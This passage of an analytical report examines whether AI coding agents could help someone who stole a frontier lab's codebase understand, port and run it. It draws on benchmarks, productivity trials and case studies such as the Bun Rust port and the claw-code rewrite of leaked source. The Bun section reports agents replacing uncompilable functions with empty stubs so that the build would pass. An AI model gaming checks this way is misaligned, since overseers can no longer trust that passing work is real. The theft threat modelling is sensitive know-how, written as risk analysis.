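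The best score on private code, 51.5%, probably underestimates what current agents can do. According to Morph, neither of Scale's boards lists Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Morph also mentions a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it comes from a collection of results that AI companies reported themselves, so it isn't comparable with the private scores. Hanks writes in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI audited the public tasks and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which is another reason to give the private scores more weight.

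So agents can do substantial work on code they have never seen, and memorization doesn't fully explain their success. Unfamiliar code may hinder a thief's agents less than these gaps suggest, because a lab's repository also relies heavily on public libraries that the models learned well in training.

### What the code does and why

Of the five tests, only SWE-QA-Pro reports separate scores for questions about what code does and questions about why it is that way. Averaged over five leading models that could explore the code, the results were:

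| Type of question | Average out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Where something is | 40.0 |
| How something works | 38.1 |
| What something is or depends on | 36.9 |
| Why something is as it is | 36.8 |

The models were best at finding things, and did about equally well on "what" and "why" questions. The 24 questions about design rationale, meaning the reasons behind a design, averaged 38.5, slightly above the overall average of 38.1. These figures don't really support Lyu and colleagues' claim that design rationale questions are particularly hard. The "why" questions that brought the average down were about performance.

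This supports the stand-in view less than it seems to, because a "why" question in a test like this has an answer that somebody could find in the code. One such question is why Hy, a programming language that translates its programs into Python, creates unnecessary temporary variables when it translates a chain of conditions. The agent that drafted the answer explained this as a deliberate choice to put correctness ahead of speed. The human annotators found instead that Hy's compiler can avoid the extra variables only when the conditions are in a special form, and the part of Hy that prepares them produces the ordinary form.

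The agent's incorrect explanation sounded reasonable and would have discouraged a newcomer from changing anything. The correct explanation shows where to make the repair, but it covers only the mechanism, not whether the programmers forgot about the special form or had some reason to avoid it. It may not be possible to learn that from the code.

RepoProbe leaves out questions of this second kind too. Yang and colleagues began with 2,613 relevant discussions and cut them to 1,107 by removing those with unusable links and those that nobody could answer from the code and the question alone. They don't say how many they removed for each reason, though the second number would have been a rough measure of author-dependence. Excluding questions that need outside knowledge makes sense for a fair test, but the scores therefore cover only questions with an answer in the repository.

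A thief often doesn't need to know why the code was written the way it was. For example, removing Hy's extra variables only requires knowing what causes them. The reasons matter more when the thief wants to change a setting and can't tell what the change would break.

### Long traces and training code

The repositories in RepoProbe average about 380,000 lines, which is large for a comprehension test but small next to a monorepo of several million. Lee and colleagues give the best indication of how models perform on larger tasks. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 was less likely to succeed the more functions a command called and the more files it touched. On 57 especially demanding commands, it succeeded 21% of the time, about half its usual rate on the same mix of repositories. A command that starts a training run would probably touch far more code than any of these.

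An agent does better if it can see what the program did when it ran. In one of the repositories, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 42% of the commands without help and on 56% with a tool that showed which functions the original program had called. A thief could get the same information, but only after rebuilding enough of the environment to run the code, so a thief who can't get the software to start will also understand it less well.

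Gistify is also the closest test to one thing a thief might want to do, which is to extract a single useful method from a huge repository. Even the best 2025 set-up failed at this almost four times in ten on ordinary public libraries. The published results stop at Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so it is unknown whether current models do much better.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from code like a lab's. OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench uses the company's internal repository, but it tests whether a model can contribute code, not whether it can explain existing code. The closest match in the comprehension tests is a handful of SWE-QA-Pro questions. The tested models averaged 33.5 out of 50 on questions about model training on graphics chips, 32.9 on running work in parallel on different kinds of processor, and 32.7 on scheduling and memory, all well below the overall average of 38.1. This fits Goedecke's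 suspicion that agents are weaker on unusual programs. But each topic has only four to nine questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 on the training questions, and the models did even worse on the routine task of packaging software for distribution. These projects also run on one machine or a few, so the questions can't show how well an agent would understand code whose behaviour depends on thousands of chips.

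## Whether AI helps people get productive in unfamiliar code

The comprehension tests measured agents working alone, whereas a thief would probably have engineers working with agents. The ideal experiment would give two groups of competent engineers the same large private codebase, with no access to the people who wrote it, and let only one group use agents. Nobody seems to have published one. Researchers have instead studied experts working in large codebases they already knew and newcomers working in very small ones, mostly with AI tools that are now outdated.

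### Experts in their own code

The best-known trial found that AI made programmers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and the researchers randomly chose the ones on which AI was allowed. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When the programmers could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the tasks took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%.

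That slowdown has probably disappeared. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they are more likely to understate the speedup than overstate it, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing. Some programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. People who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

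Neither trial included newcomers, and an agent might slow down an expert but help a newcomer, because newcomers spend much more of their time searching the code. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert needs 10 minutes to find the right place for a repair and 50 minutes to make the change, while a newcomer needs 240 minutes to find the place and 60 to make the change. If an agent halves the search time but adds 20 minutes of writing instructions and checking results, the expert's total rises from 60 minutes to 75, while the newcomer's falls from 300 to 200. A slowdown among people who already know the code could therefore coexist with a large gain for newcomers.

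In Anthropic's (2025) survey of its own staff, one engineer describes a "cold start problem". Claude lacks much of what the engineer knows about the team's codebase, and doing a task by hand can be quicker than explaining it all. A thief's engineers lack that knowledge too, so they don't have this quicker alternative to using Claude.

The example favors the newcomer by assuming that they can check the agent's work as quickly as an expert can. In METR's first trial, the programmers knew the code well enough to spot mistakes, and another developer usually reviewed each change before it was merged. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* gives some idea of how much work that checking takes. It examines open-source projects after GitHub released Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Productivity rose, mainly because less experienced contributors on the edge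 of a project got more done, but the code also needed more rework. A project's core developers can do that rework, but a thief has no such developers, so any mistakes the newcomers miss stay in the code until something fails.

### Newcomers in a small codebase

Two experiments at Oregon State University used code that was new to the participants. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) gave ten undergraduates a web application of 3,818 lines. The students added one feature without Copilot and then a very similar feature with it. With Copilot they worked 35% faster and made 50% more progress. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 15 graduate students and added a test of how well they understood the application. The first part of the feature took about ten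 and a half minutes with Copilot and 21 minutes without it, and the students' code passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. But the students scored 48% on the comprehension test after working with Copilot and 52% after working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In both experiments, everybody worked without Copilot first. By the time the students got it, they had already spent up to half an hour in the same application, building a feature in the same three steps. The first step was to add something to a form, for example, and by then they knew where the forms were. Some of the time saved therefore came from practice, and neither experiment can show how much. The extra time with the code should also have improved the students' comprehension, but their scores didn't rise. With only 15 students, though, the test could have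 missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Some students got a lot done with very little understanding. One passed all 13 tests by pasting in the first solution that Copilot offered, and scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. Another passed nine tests but scored nothing on the questions about how removing a piece of code would affect the application. Ten of the 15 said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application. The students with higher comprehension scores went from writing code back to looking at it about 11 times a session, while the others did so about twice. That may be why the higher scorers understood more, or they may have been better programmers to begin with.

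*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, avoided the problem with the order by having half of its 69 participants use AI first. Each participant, 14 of whom were professional programmers, did one task with AI tools and one without. One task was to extend or repair a supplied program of between about 110 and 960 lines. Within the 75-minute limit, the median participant completed more than twice as much of a task with AI as without it. Participants then answered questions about the code they had just written, and the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. The difference was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why a participant had done something in a certain way, according to a summary in the newsletter RDEL, *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*

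The same summary describes writing a test suite for a program that had none, a task a thief might well have to do. AI raised median completeness from 42.5% to 100%, but the median share of correct answers about the new tests fell from 100% to 67%. A thief would probably accept that trade, since a test suite is useful to an agent even if no human can explain it. But nobody can be sure that the tests check the right things without understanding them.

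All of these programs are tiny. A good programmer could read 3,818 lines in a day or two, so AI can't save much time. In a codebase of several million lines, which nobody can read in full, an agent that finds the right fifty lines might save weeks, but it might also be wrong more often, as the comprehension benchmarks suggest. The Oregon State results are therefore weak evidence of how much time a thief would save, but they do show that newcomers can make working changes to code they don't understand.

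### Whether a thief needs to understand the code

A thief's engineers would also have to use internal libraries they had never seen. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a similar situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment for Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, did two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. All then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster, partly because some spent so long writing questions to it.

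The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | Time on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Did some of the work, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors, over and over | 31 minutes | 24% |
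| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |

Only 26 people had the assistant, so each row describes just a handful, and they chose their own approach. Even so, the people who learned the most took only a few minutes longer than those who handed over all the work. If that held for larger jobs, a thief's engineers could get both results and understanding with little extra time. The slowest group also learned the least, as one would expect of people who can't tell why the code fails and keep asking for another fix.

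The assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current agent could probably do both tasks without help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much time AI saves now. The finding about learning is more likely to still hold, because someone who gives an agent the whole task sees even less of how the library works.

A thief doesn't need to understand the code when a quick check shows whether something works. If a certain driver version fixes the build, for example, nobody needs to know why. Understanding matters more when a change has effects that appear late or in another part of the system. The student who passed nine tests but couldn't predict the effect of removing code would struggle to adapt training code to a different cluster, because that means changing many settings that affect other files. Engineers can undo a mistake that causes a crash within a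 minute and try again. But if a mistake only makes the training loss slightly too high after a day on thousands of chips, they have to work out which of their recent changes to suspect, which will be hard if they pasted those changes in without reading them.

Engineers can ask an agent about unfamiliar code, and it may answer correctly. They then need their own understanding only to judge whether to believe the answer. In Anthropic's survey, a security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought that only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

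Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests how much experience people need. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how much the user in each session seemed to know about the task. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people with software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

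Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate. If the same is true of a lab's code, a thief needs people who know how to train large models, but gains less from people who know the lab's own system in depth. That would support the stand-in view for a rival lab, but not for a criminal gang of novices in the field.

The comparison isn't an experiment, however, and the rating may be partly circular. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a person could look like a novice because the session was going badly. A typical session also had only about four exchanges, while a thief's engineers would need to keep a project going for weeks or months.

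### What AI companies report about their own staff

Anthropic's staff survey and a report from OpenAI concern the kind of codebase a thief would most want. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude daily to understand existing code and 55% used it daily for debugging. On the security team, nearly half of Claude Code use was for understanding code. One employee reported sending 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer missed having junior colleagues ask questions but thought they now got better answers and learned faster.

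The share of questions that go to Claude overstates how much help from colleagues it replaces, because the same employee also asks far more questions than before. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week, and now asks forty but takes 85% of them to Claude, still asks colleagues six, probably the hard ones. Another employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that "the last 20% is crucial".

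Respondents estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, but there are several reasons to discount that figure. The survey wasn't anonymous, Anthropic sells the product, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Such estimates can also be unreliable. Participants in METR's first trial thought they had saved a fifth of their time when they had lost about as much. And respondents said that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building dashboards to display data. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked, partly because AI changes which tasks people take on. A thief who wants a working copy of a training system has a fixed job, so taking on extra tasks wouldn't help. On the other hand, the survey is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal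 since then.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has evidence of what people did as well as what they thought. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer new questions per day in an internal support channel where they ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel where people answer them. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements. Staff say that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

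This is the most direct support for the stand-in view so far. The questions were about private systems at a leading lab and used to go to the people who build and run them. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, which should have produced more questions, but there were fewer. Questions may also have fallen because the infrastructure became more reliable or researchers got more used to it. OpenAI doesn't say which kinds of question disappeared. If most were routine, such as why a job wouldn't start, the hard ones may still go to people. People also still intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

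Companies that sell coding agents often claim that AI shortens onboarding, the time a new employee needs to become productive. Their figures are weak evidence even when accurate, because they usually measure how soon a new employee's first changes are merged, or how many changes follow. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can increase the number of lines, commits or merged changes without anybody getting more done, because the code may be wordier or people may split one job into several. This weakness applies to Anthropic's report that each engineer merged 67% more changes per day after the company adopted Claude Code. The Oregon State students also showed that people can make a working change long before they understand the surrounding code. Sellers choose which customers to write about, and seldom compare new employees who have AI with others who joined at the same time and don't. A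 company that introduces agents may also improve its documentation for them, which helps new employees whether or not they use the agents.

### What insiders have and a thief lacks

A new employee at a lab also has three kinds of help that a thief would lack, the first of which is colleagues. The Anthropic employee who depended on the team for the last 20% could talk to them, and OpenAI's researchers can still post in the support channel. A colleague may notice when an insider's agent gives a wrong answer, while a thief's engineers may not discover the mistake until it has ruined a training run.

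Insiders also have access to live systems. When an experiment fails at OpenAI, an agent with the right permissions can look at the machine it failed on, compare it with one that works, change something and restart the job. Much of what looks like knowledge of the code may come from being able to try things on the system the code was written for. A thief has to build a substitute first, and until it works, an agent can't tell whether a failure comes from the code or the substitute.

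Finally, insiders have internal records, such as old support threads, notes on past incidents and logs of earlier runs. An agent that can search them may find that somebody has already solved the same problem. A thief gets only the records that were in the repository.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse people and agents do without this help, so we can't infer from OpenAI's falling support traffic how well a thief's agents would cope. A lab could test this fairly directly by giving experienced outside engineers a copy of its repository and a separate cluster. The engineers could use agents but couldn't contact the lab's staff or access its internal network, and the lab would record how long they took to get a training run going and where they got stuck.

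## Porting and rewriting a codebase with AI agents

In 2024 Patel expected porting to be a serious obstacle for a thief whose hardware differed from the lab's. Since then programmers have used agents to port several programs, some with hundreds of thousands of lines, and have published how long the work took and what it cost. A thief would mostly be adapting code to new hardware in the same language, while nearly all of these ports only changed the programming language. They are still the best evidence of how much of a port an agent can do without help from the people who wrote the original.

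### The steps of a port

An agent goes about a port much as a careful programmer would.

1. It maps the program. It lists the modules, works out which ones depend on which, and writes down how each common pattern in the old code should look in the new code.
2. It translates the modules, usually file by file.
3. It compiles the result. The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the new language and reports the line at fault, so its error messages give the agent a list of jobs.
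4. It runs the test suite, which produces a second list of jobs.
5. It repairs whatever failed, then compiles and tests again until nothing fails.

The fourth step matters most because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. A newcomer who wasn't sure what a function should return used to ask the person who wrote it. A test records the answer to one such question by pairing an input with the output it should produce, in a form a computer can check. A good test suite answers thousands of the questions about intended behaviour that GitHub's tutorial would send to a human expert, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody thought to test.

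### JustHTML, a port by an outsider

*I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025) describes a port that needed almost no human work. JustHTML is a library by Emil Stenström that reads the code of web pages. Simon Willison, a programmer who had tried the library but hadn't written it, told OpenAI's agent to study the Python code and plan a JavaScript version. He read the plan and asked for an early version that could handle one simple page. He then typed "OK do the rest, commit and push often" and went out.

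About four hours after Willison had the idea, the agent had written 9,000 lines of JavaScript that passed about 9,200 tests. Willison had typed eight prompts. The work would have cost $29.41 at OpenAI's API prices, but Willison's $20 monthly subscription covered it. Stenström had spent a couple of months on the Python version as a side project, also with agents. The comparison is rough, because Stenström was partly testing how far agents could get, but it suggests that an agent's job is much easier when it has finished code to copy.

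Stenström and Willison both used tests that HTML parser developers share publicly. These tests are based on the HTML standard, which specifies exactly how a parser must handle a web page, even a faulty one. GPT-5.2 had probably also seen other HTML parsers in training. A lab's training code has no such public standard, so a thief would depend on whatever tests the lab had put in the repository.

Willison concluded that an agent will very probably end up solving any problem that someone can reduce to a robust test suite. He left open whether anyone should trust such code in production and how much better an expert team's version would be.

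### Bun, a port by the original author

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, and runs tests. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to port it to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a large port, though Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model.

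The Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out, for every data structure in the program, how long each piece of memory has to last. Rust makes programmers express much of this in the code, but in Zig, Bun's programmers had often kept track of it in their heads. The agents reconstructed this knowledge by tracing how the program runs, a kind of recovery that Naur thought impossible. However, Sumner read the guide and the agents' findings before using them, and could spot mistakes that a stranger would have missed.

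After a trial on three files, as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults after seeing only the new code, not the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. The agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors in roughly twelve hours, but the program then crashed on startup. The agents got its commands running one at a time and moved on to the tests.

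Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. Willison (2026) pointed out that they could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program must pass. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and chip on 14 May, eleven days after the work started. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase thoroughly would have needed a year.

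#### What Sumner contributed

Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, several agents ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner forbade those commands. Later, when the aim was to get everything to compile, agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the replacements stopped within hours. Before accepting the port, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that none were skipped.

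An experienced engineer who had never seen Bun could have done all of that, but Sumner's other contributions drew on past experience. Sumner chose to port everything at once because of an earlier port, done by hand, from which Bun had grown. Sumner also read a lot of the new code beside the old and could tell whether the two did the same thing. Nobody knows how much this experience mattered, because the port hasn't been repeated with someone new to Bun in charge.

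Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation, with the same architecture and as few changes in behaviour as possible. An agent doing that rarely has to know why a part is the way it is, because the old code already shows what the new code should do. A line-by-line translation also preserves the program's structure, whether or not anyone understands it, and so avoids the kind of damage that Naur's group B did. However, a thief who doesn't understand the old code will find the new code no easier to understand. Sumner writes only that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust version.

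#### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, one kind of check runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves the check that looks just like it, and any code inside it, out of the version that users get. One such check contained a step that Bun needed to update a web page while a programmer was editing it, so the step ran in the developers' version but not in the users' version.

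Another fault resembles the number 8 in the imagined training repository. The Zig code set the size of a storage block to 2,048, but an agent used 64 as a temporary value and left a comment to fill in the real one later, which nobody did. This lowered the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. More than a million checks had passed because none involved that many files.

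Bun has a large public following, so people find faults like these quickly. A thief's copy of a training system would have a few dozen users at most, so a similar fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

#### Whether the port was finished

Claude Code, which is built on Bun, switched to the Rust version on 17 June, so the port was running on a great many computers within about five weeks of passing its tests. Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code. During those weeks and afterwards, the team ran eleven rounds of security review and set up a system that continuously feeds Bun random input.

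Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, is more sceptical. On 27 July, eleven weeks after its last official release, Bun still had no official release of the Rust version. The number of changes proposed by Bun's bot and awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in under three weeks. Lockwood also notes that the $165,000 doesn't seem to include the machines that ran the tests. These are fair objections to the idea that agents finished rewriting Bun in eleven days, but they matter less for a thief, who has no public release to prepare and can tolerate a backlog.

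In a job advertisement, Microsoft had already set a more ambitious target of one engineer porting a million lines in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a codebase of several million lines in months, and worries that board members in government and finance will believe it. The Bun port exceeded Microsoft's target in lines per day, but old government and banking systems probably lack tests comparable to Bun's, and their developers have often retired.

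### Ports that kept the old program running

GitHub took longer to port its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust, and never switched off the original. The runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding agent. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that agents wrote most of the new version, more than 800,000 lines of Rust, in about fourteen and a half weeks for roughly $120,000. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

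Stephen Toub, the engineer GitHub's publicity credited with the port, led the work. His teammates reviewed it and wrote the code that connects the runtime to other programs. Whether or not Toub knew the TypeScript version well at the start, he had colleagues who did. However, Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that the team replaced the runtime piece by piece, in 128 batches of changes, and kept releasing new versions during the migration. An interface called N-API let the remaining TypeScript call the new Rust parts, so each part could run in an otherwise unchanged program. If something broke after a batch, the team knew roughly where to look. By late August, GitHub (2026) had announced that its command-line agent ran on the Rust version, although the terminal interface was still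 in TypeScript. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was at least three times faster.

Developers can also check a port by comparing its output with that of the running original. Willison (2026) quotes a programmer who used Claude Code and Codex to port part of a JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript, from C++ to Rust. The programmer ran both versions on the same input and required their output to match byte for byte. The port was about 25,000 lines long and took two weeks, with no known faults. It needed much closer supervision than JustHTML. The programmer decided what to port and in what order, and gave the agents hundreds of small instructions.

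This method could make up for a thin test suite. Anyone who can run the original can feed it thousands of inputs and save the outputs as tests, and an agent can write the scripts to do it. The saved outputs include the original's mistakes, but that doesn't matter to a thief who wants the same behaviour. The hard part is getting the original to run. GitHub had a working copy in daily use, whereas a thief has source code for a system that starts only inside the lab. A thief who can run a few modules separately can get reliable tests for those, but has to guess how the rest behaves.

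### The Claude Code leak

The closest public case to a thief's position is the leak of Claude Code's source code, about 512,000 lines of TypeScript, on 31 March 2026. Strangers could read all of the code but had nobody at Anthropic to ask about it. Within hours, one of them used OpenAI's Codex to help rewrite it in Python and published the result as claw-code. Claw Code (2026) is the project's own account of these events.

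The founder's speed made claw-code famous, but the first version did very little. According to its early documentation, a user could print a summary of the project, list Claude Code's commands and tools, and simulate several ways of connecting to a remote machine. None of the commands in the documentation's introduction would get a language model to write or change code, which is Claude Code's purpose. The Python files for commands and tools contained descriptions of them.

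The developers also provided a command that compared the Python version with a copy of the leaked source, if the user had one. They reported progress as a closer match in the names of files, subsystems, commands and tools. The introduction to Claw Code acknowledges that the Python version was "not yet" equivalent to the original when running and had fewer working parts. Matching names is easy and shows that an agent has read the code, whereas Bun's agents had to reproduce what the program did 1.4 million times over.

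#### From Python to Rust

The developers had started again in Rust before the first day was over. Claw Code's *Parity Status* (2026) reports that by 3 April, three days later, three authors had produced 48,599 lines of Rust, with 2,568 lines of tests. The Rust version was less than a tenth of the size of the original. The developers had ten scripted scenarios for comparing behaviour. They were still replacing placeholders with working code, and had just done so for the tool that lets the agent ask its user a question. Around this time, Claw Code's *claw-code-parity* advertised the project as maintained by agents, "not by human hands".

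By July 2026 the Rust version was the main one and made up 96% of the code, and the developers no longer treated the Python files as the program. Users could run prompts in it through their own paid accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. They had to compile it themselves because the project offered no ready-made program. The public Rust package registry had a package with the project's name, but it was an abandoned stub with a notice that the program had been renamed.

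The introduction to Claw Code names no company or project that relied on it. It highlights the number of GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a repository. The first 50,000 came within two hours of publication, when there was no working agent to use, so they reflect interest in the leak. There is far better evidence that Bun's port is used, since every recent copy of Claude Code contains it.

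The overnight rewrite is weak evidence for both the stand-in view and the cheap-software view, because it didn't produce a working copy. The Rust version is more interesting because outsiders using agents built a program that could exchange messages with a model within days or weeks. But it is hard to tell how much the leak helped them. The source of OpenAI's Codex agent was already public, and a competent team could have built a simple harness from that or from scratch.

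The developers also did not need to rewrite the code to benefit from it. They wanted a project they could publish openly, and chose a new language partly for that reason. Their rewrite therefore does not show how quickly somebody could have used the leaked TypeScript itself.

#### A client program

Claude Code is also an easier target than a lab's training system. It runs on an ordinary laptop and uses a model hosted on the provider's computers. Anyone with an account can send requests to that model, so claw-code's developers had access to the most expensive component from the start, whereas a stolen training system comes with no such service.

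Programs like Claude Code are also easier to port because developers can test a port by giving it programming tasks and counting how many it completes. Claw-code's developers hardly did this in those first days. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes this kind of testing on a port of Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's agent. A language model translated Codex CLI's 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and scores on public benchmarks for coding agents guided each round of improvement. Python is more compact than Rust, but that can't account for a sixteenfold reduction, so the port must have left out or simplified a good deal that hardly affected the scores.

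That is encouraging for a thief, who seldom wants a whole repository. But training code can take much longer to test than a benchmark task, which a coding agent can attempt in minutes. The equivalent score for training code is the quality of the model it trains, and at full scale each measurement takes weeks on thousands of chips.

### Comparing the cases

| Port | Did anyone in charge know the original? | Tests available | Environment changed | Result |
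|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustHTML, by Willison | No | About 9,200 public tests | Language | Passed the tests in about four hours |
| Bun, by Sumner | Yes, its creator | Nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux | Language | In use inside Claude Code after about six weeks, with 19 known faults, since fixed |
| Copilot runtime, by Toub | Teammates did | Automated tests, with the old version still running | Language | In use in GitHub's command-line agent |
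| JavaScript engine, quoted by Willison | Apparently | An existing test suite, and output from the old version | Language | Identical output after two weeks |
| Codex CLI, by Wang and Sengupta | Unclear | Public benchmarks for coding agents | Language | A much smaller program that can do benchmark tasks |
| claw-code, first Python version | No | A comparison of names with the leaked source | Language | Printed lists and summaries |
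| claw-code, Rust version | No | Ten scripted scenarios by 3 April | Language | Could send prompts to a model by July |

JustHTML and claw-code both had outsiders in charge, but their results differ enormously. JustHTML is much smaller, and Willison didn't have to worry about leaked code, but the tests seem to be the main reason for the difference. Willison's agent could check at any time whether its work was correct, while claw-code's first agent could check only whether its lists matched. These cases suggest that a thorough test suite would help a thief more than the author's goodwill would, at least for a port that keeps the program's behaviour the same. However, there are only a handful of cases, all from people who thought the result was worth publishing.

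The fourth column gives reason for caution, because every port ran on the same kinds of computer as the original and none had to replace a company's internal services. Bun even kept its C and C++ libraries, including the engine that executes JavaScript, so the agents did not have to rewrite some of the hardest parts. Moving a training system to another make of chip, by contrast, means rewriting its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, and adjusting how thousands of chips share the work.

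### Tests for a training system

A thief who takes a lab's repository normally gets the tests stored in it. Many probably check small things on one machine, such as whether a function splits a file correctly, and an agent could use those at once. Others need conditions that only the lab has. For example, testing whether a training run recovers when part of a cluster fails requires a cluster. Even some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or use up every network connection on a machine, and they crashed Sumner's computer several times.

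Matching the original's output is harder too. The JavaScript engine's programmer could require identical bytes, but two makes of chip may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a correct port of training code will usually give slightly different results. Somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. An agent can apply a tolerance recorded in the repository, but if there isn't one, the thief faces the same question about the training loss as the imagined newcomer.

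A thief with a few chips of the lab's own type could partly overcome this by running a small model on the original code, saving the results at each step, and comparing them with the ported version's results. That would catch most arithmetic mistakes, but not one like Bun's storage limit, which appears only when the numbers get large.

Where tests cover the code, the price of the agents' work is no longer much of an obstacle. The Bun port cost about 31 cents per line of original code. At that rate, porting five million lines would cost around $1.5 million, and a thief would want to port only a fraction of a monorepo. Bun had excellent tests and its creator at hand, and without them the rate could be several times higher. Even then, the bill would be small for anyone who can afford a cluster of several thousand chips, and failed runs on that cluster would soon cost more than the port.

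## Whether AI can supply the judgement needed to train and serve frontier models

Once agents have ported stolen training code and checked it on a few chips, a thief who wants a frontier model has to run the code on thousands of chips for weeks. On the judgement view, the theft stops helping at this stage, because the people who know how a large run should behave are still at the lab. Agents can replace those people only if the agents can make the same decisions during a run, or if the thief can tolerate the agents' mistakes.

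### The decisions in a large training run

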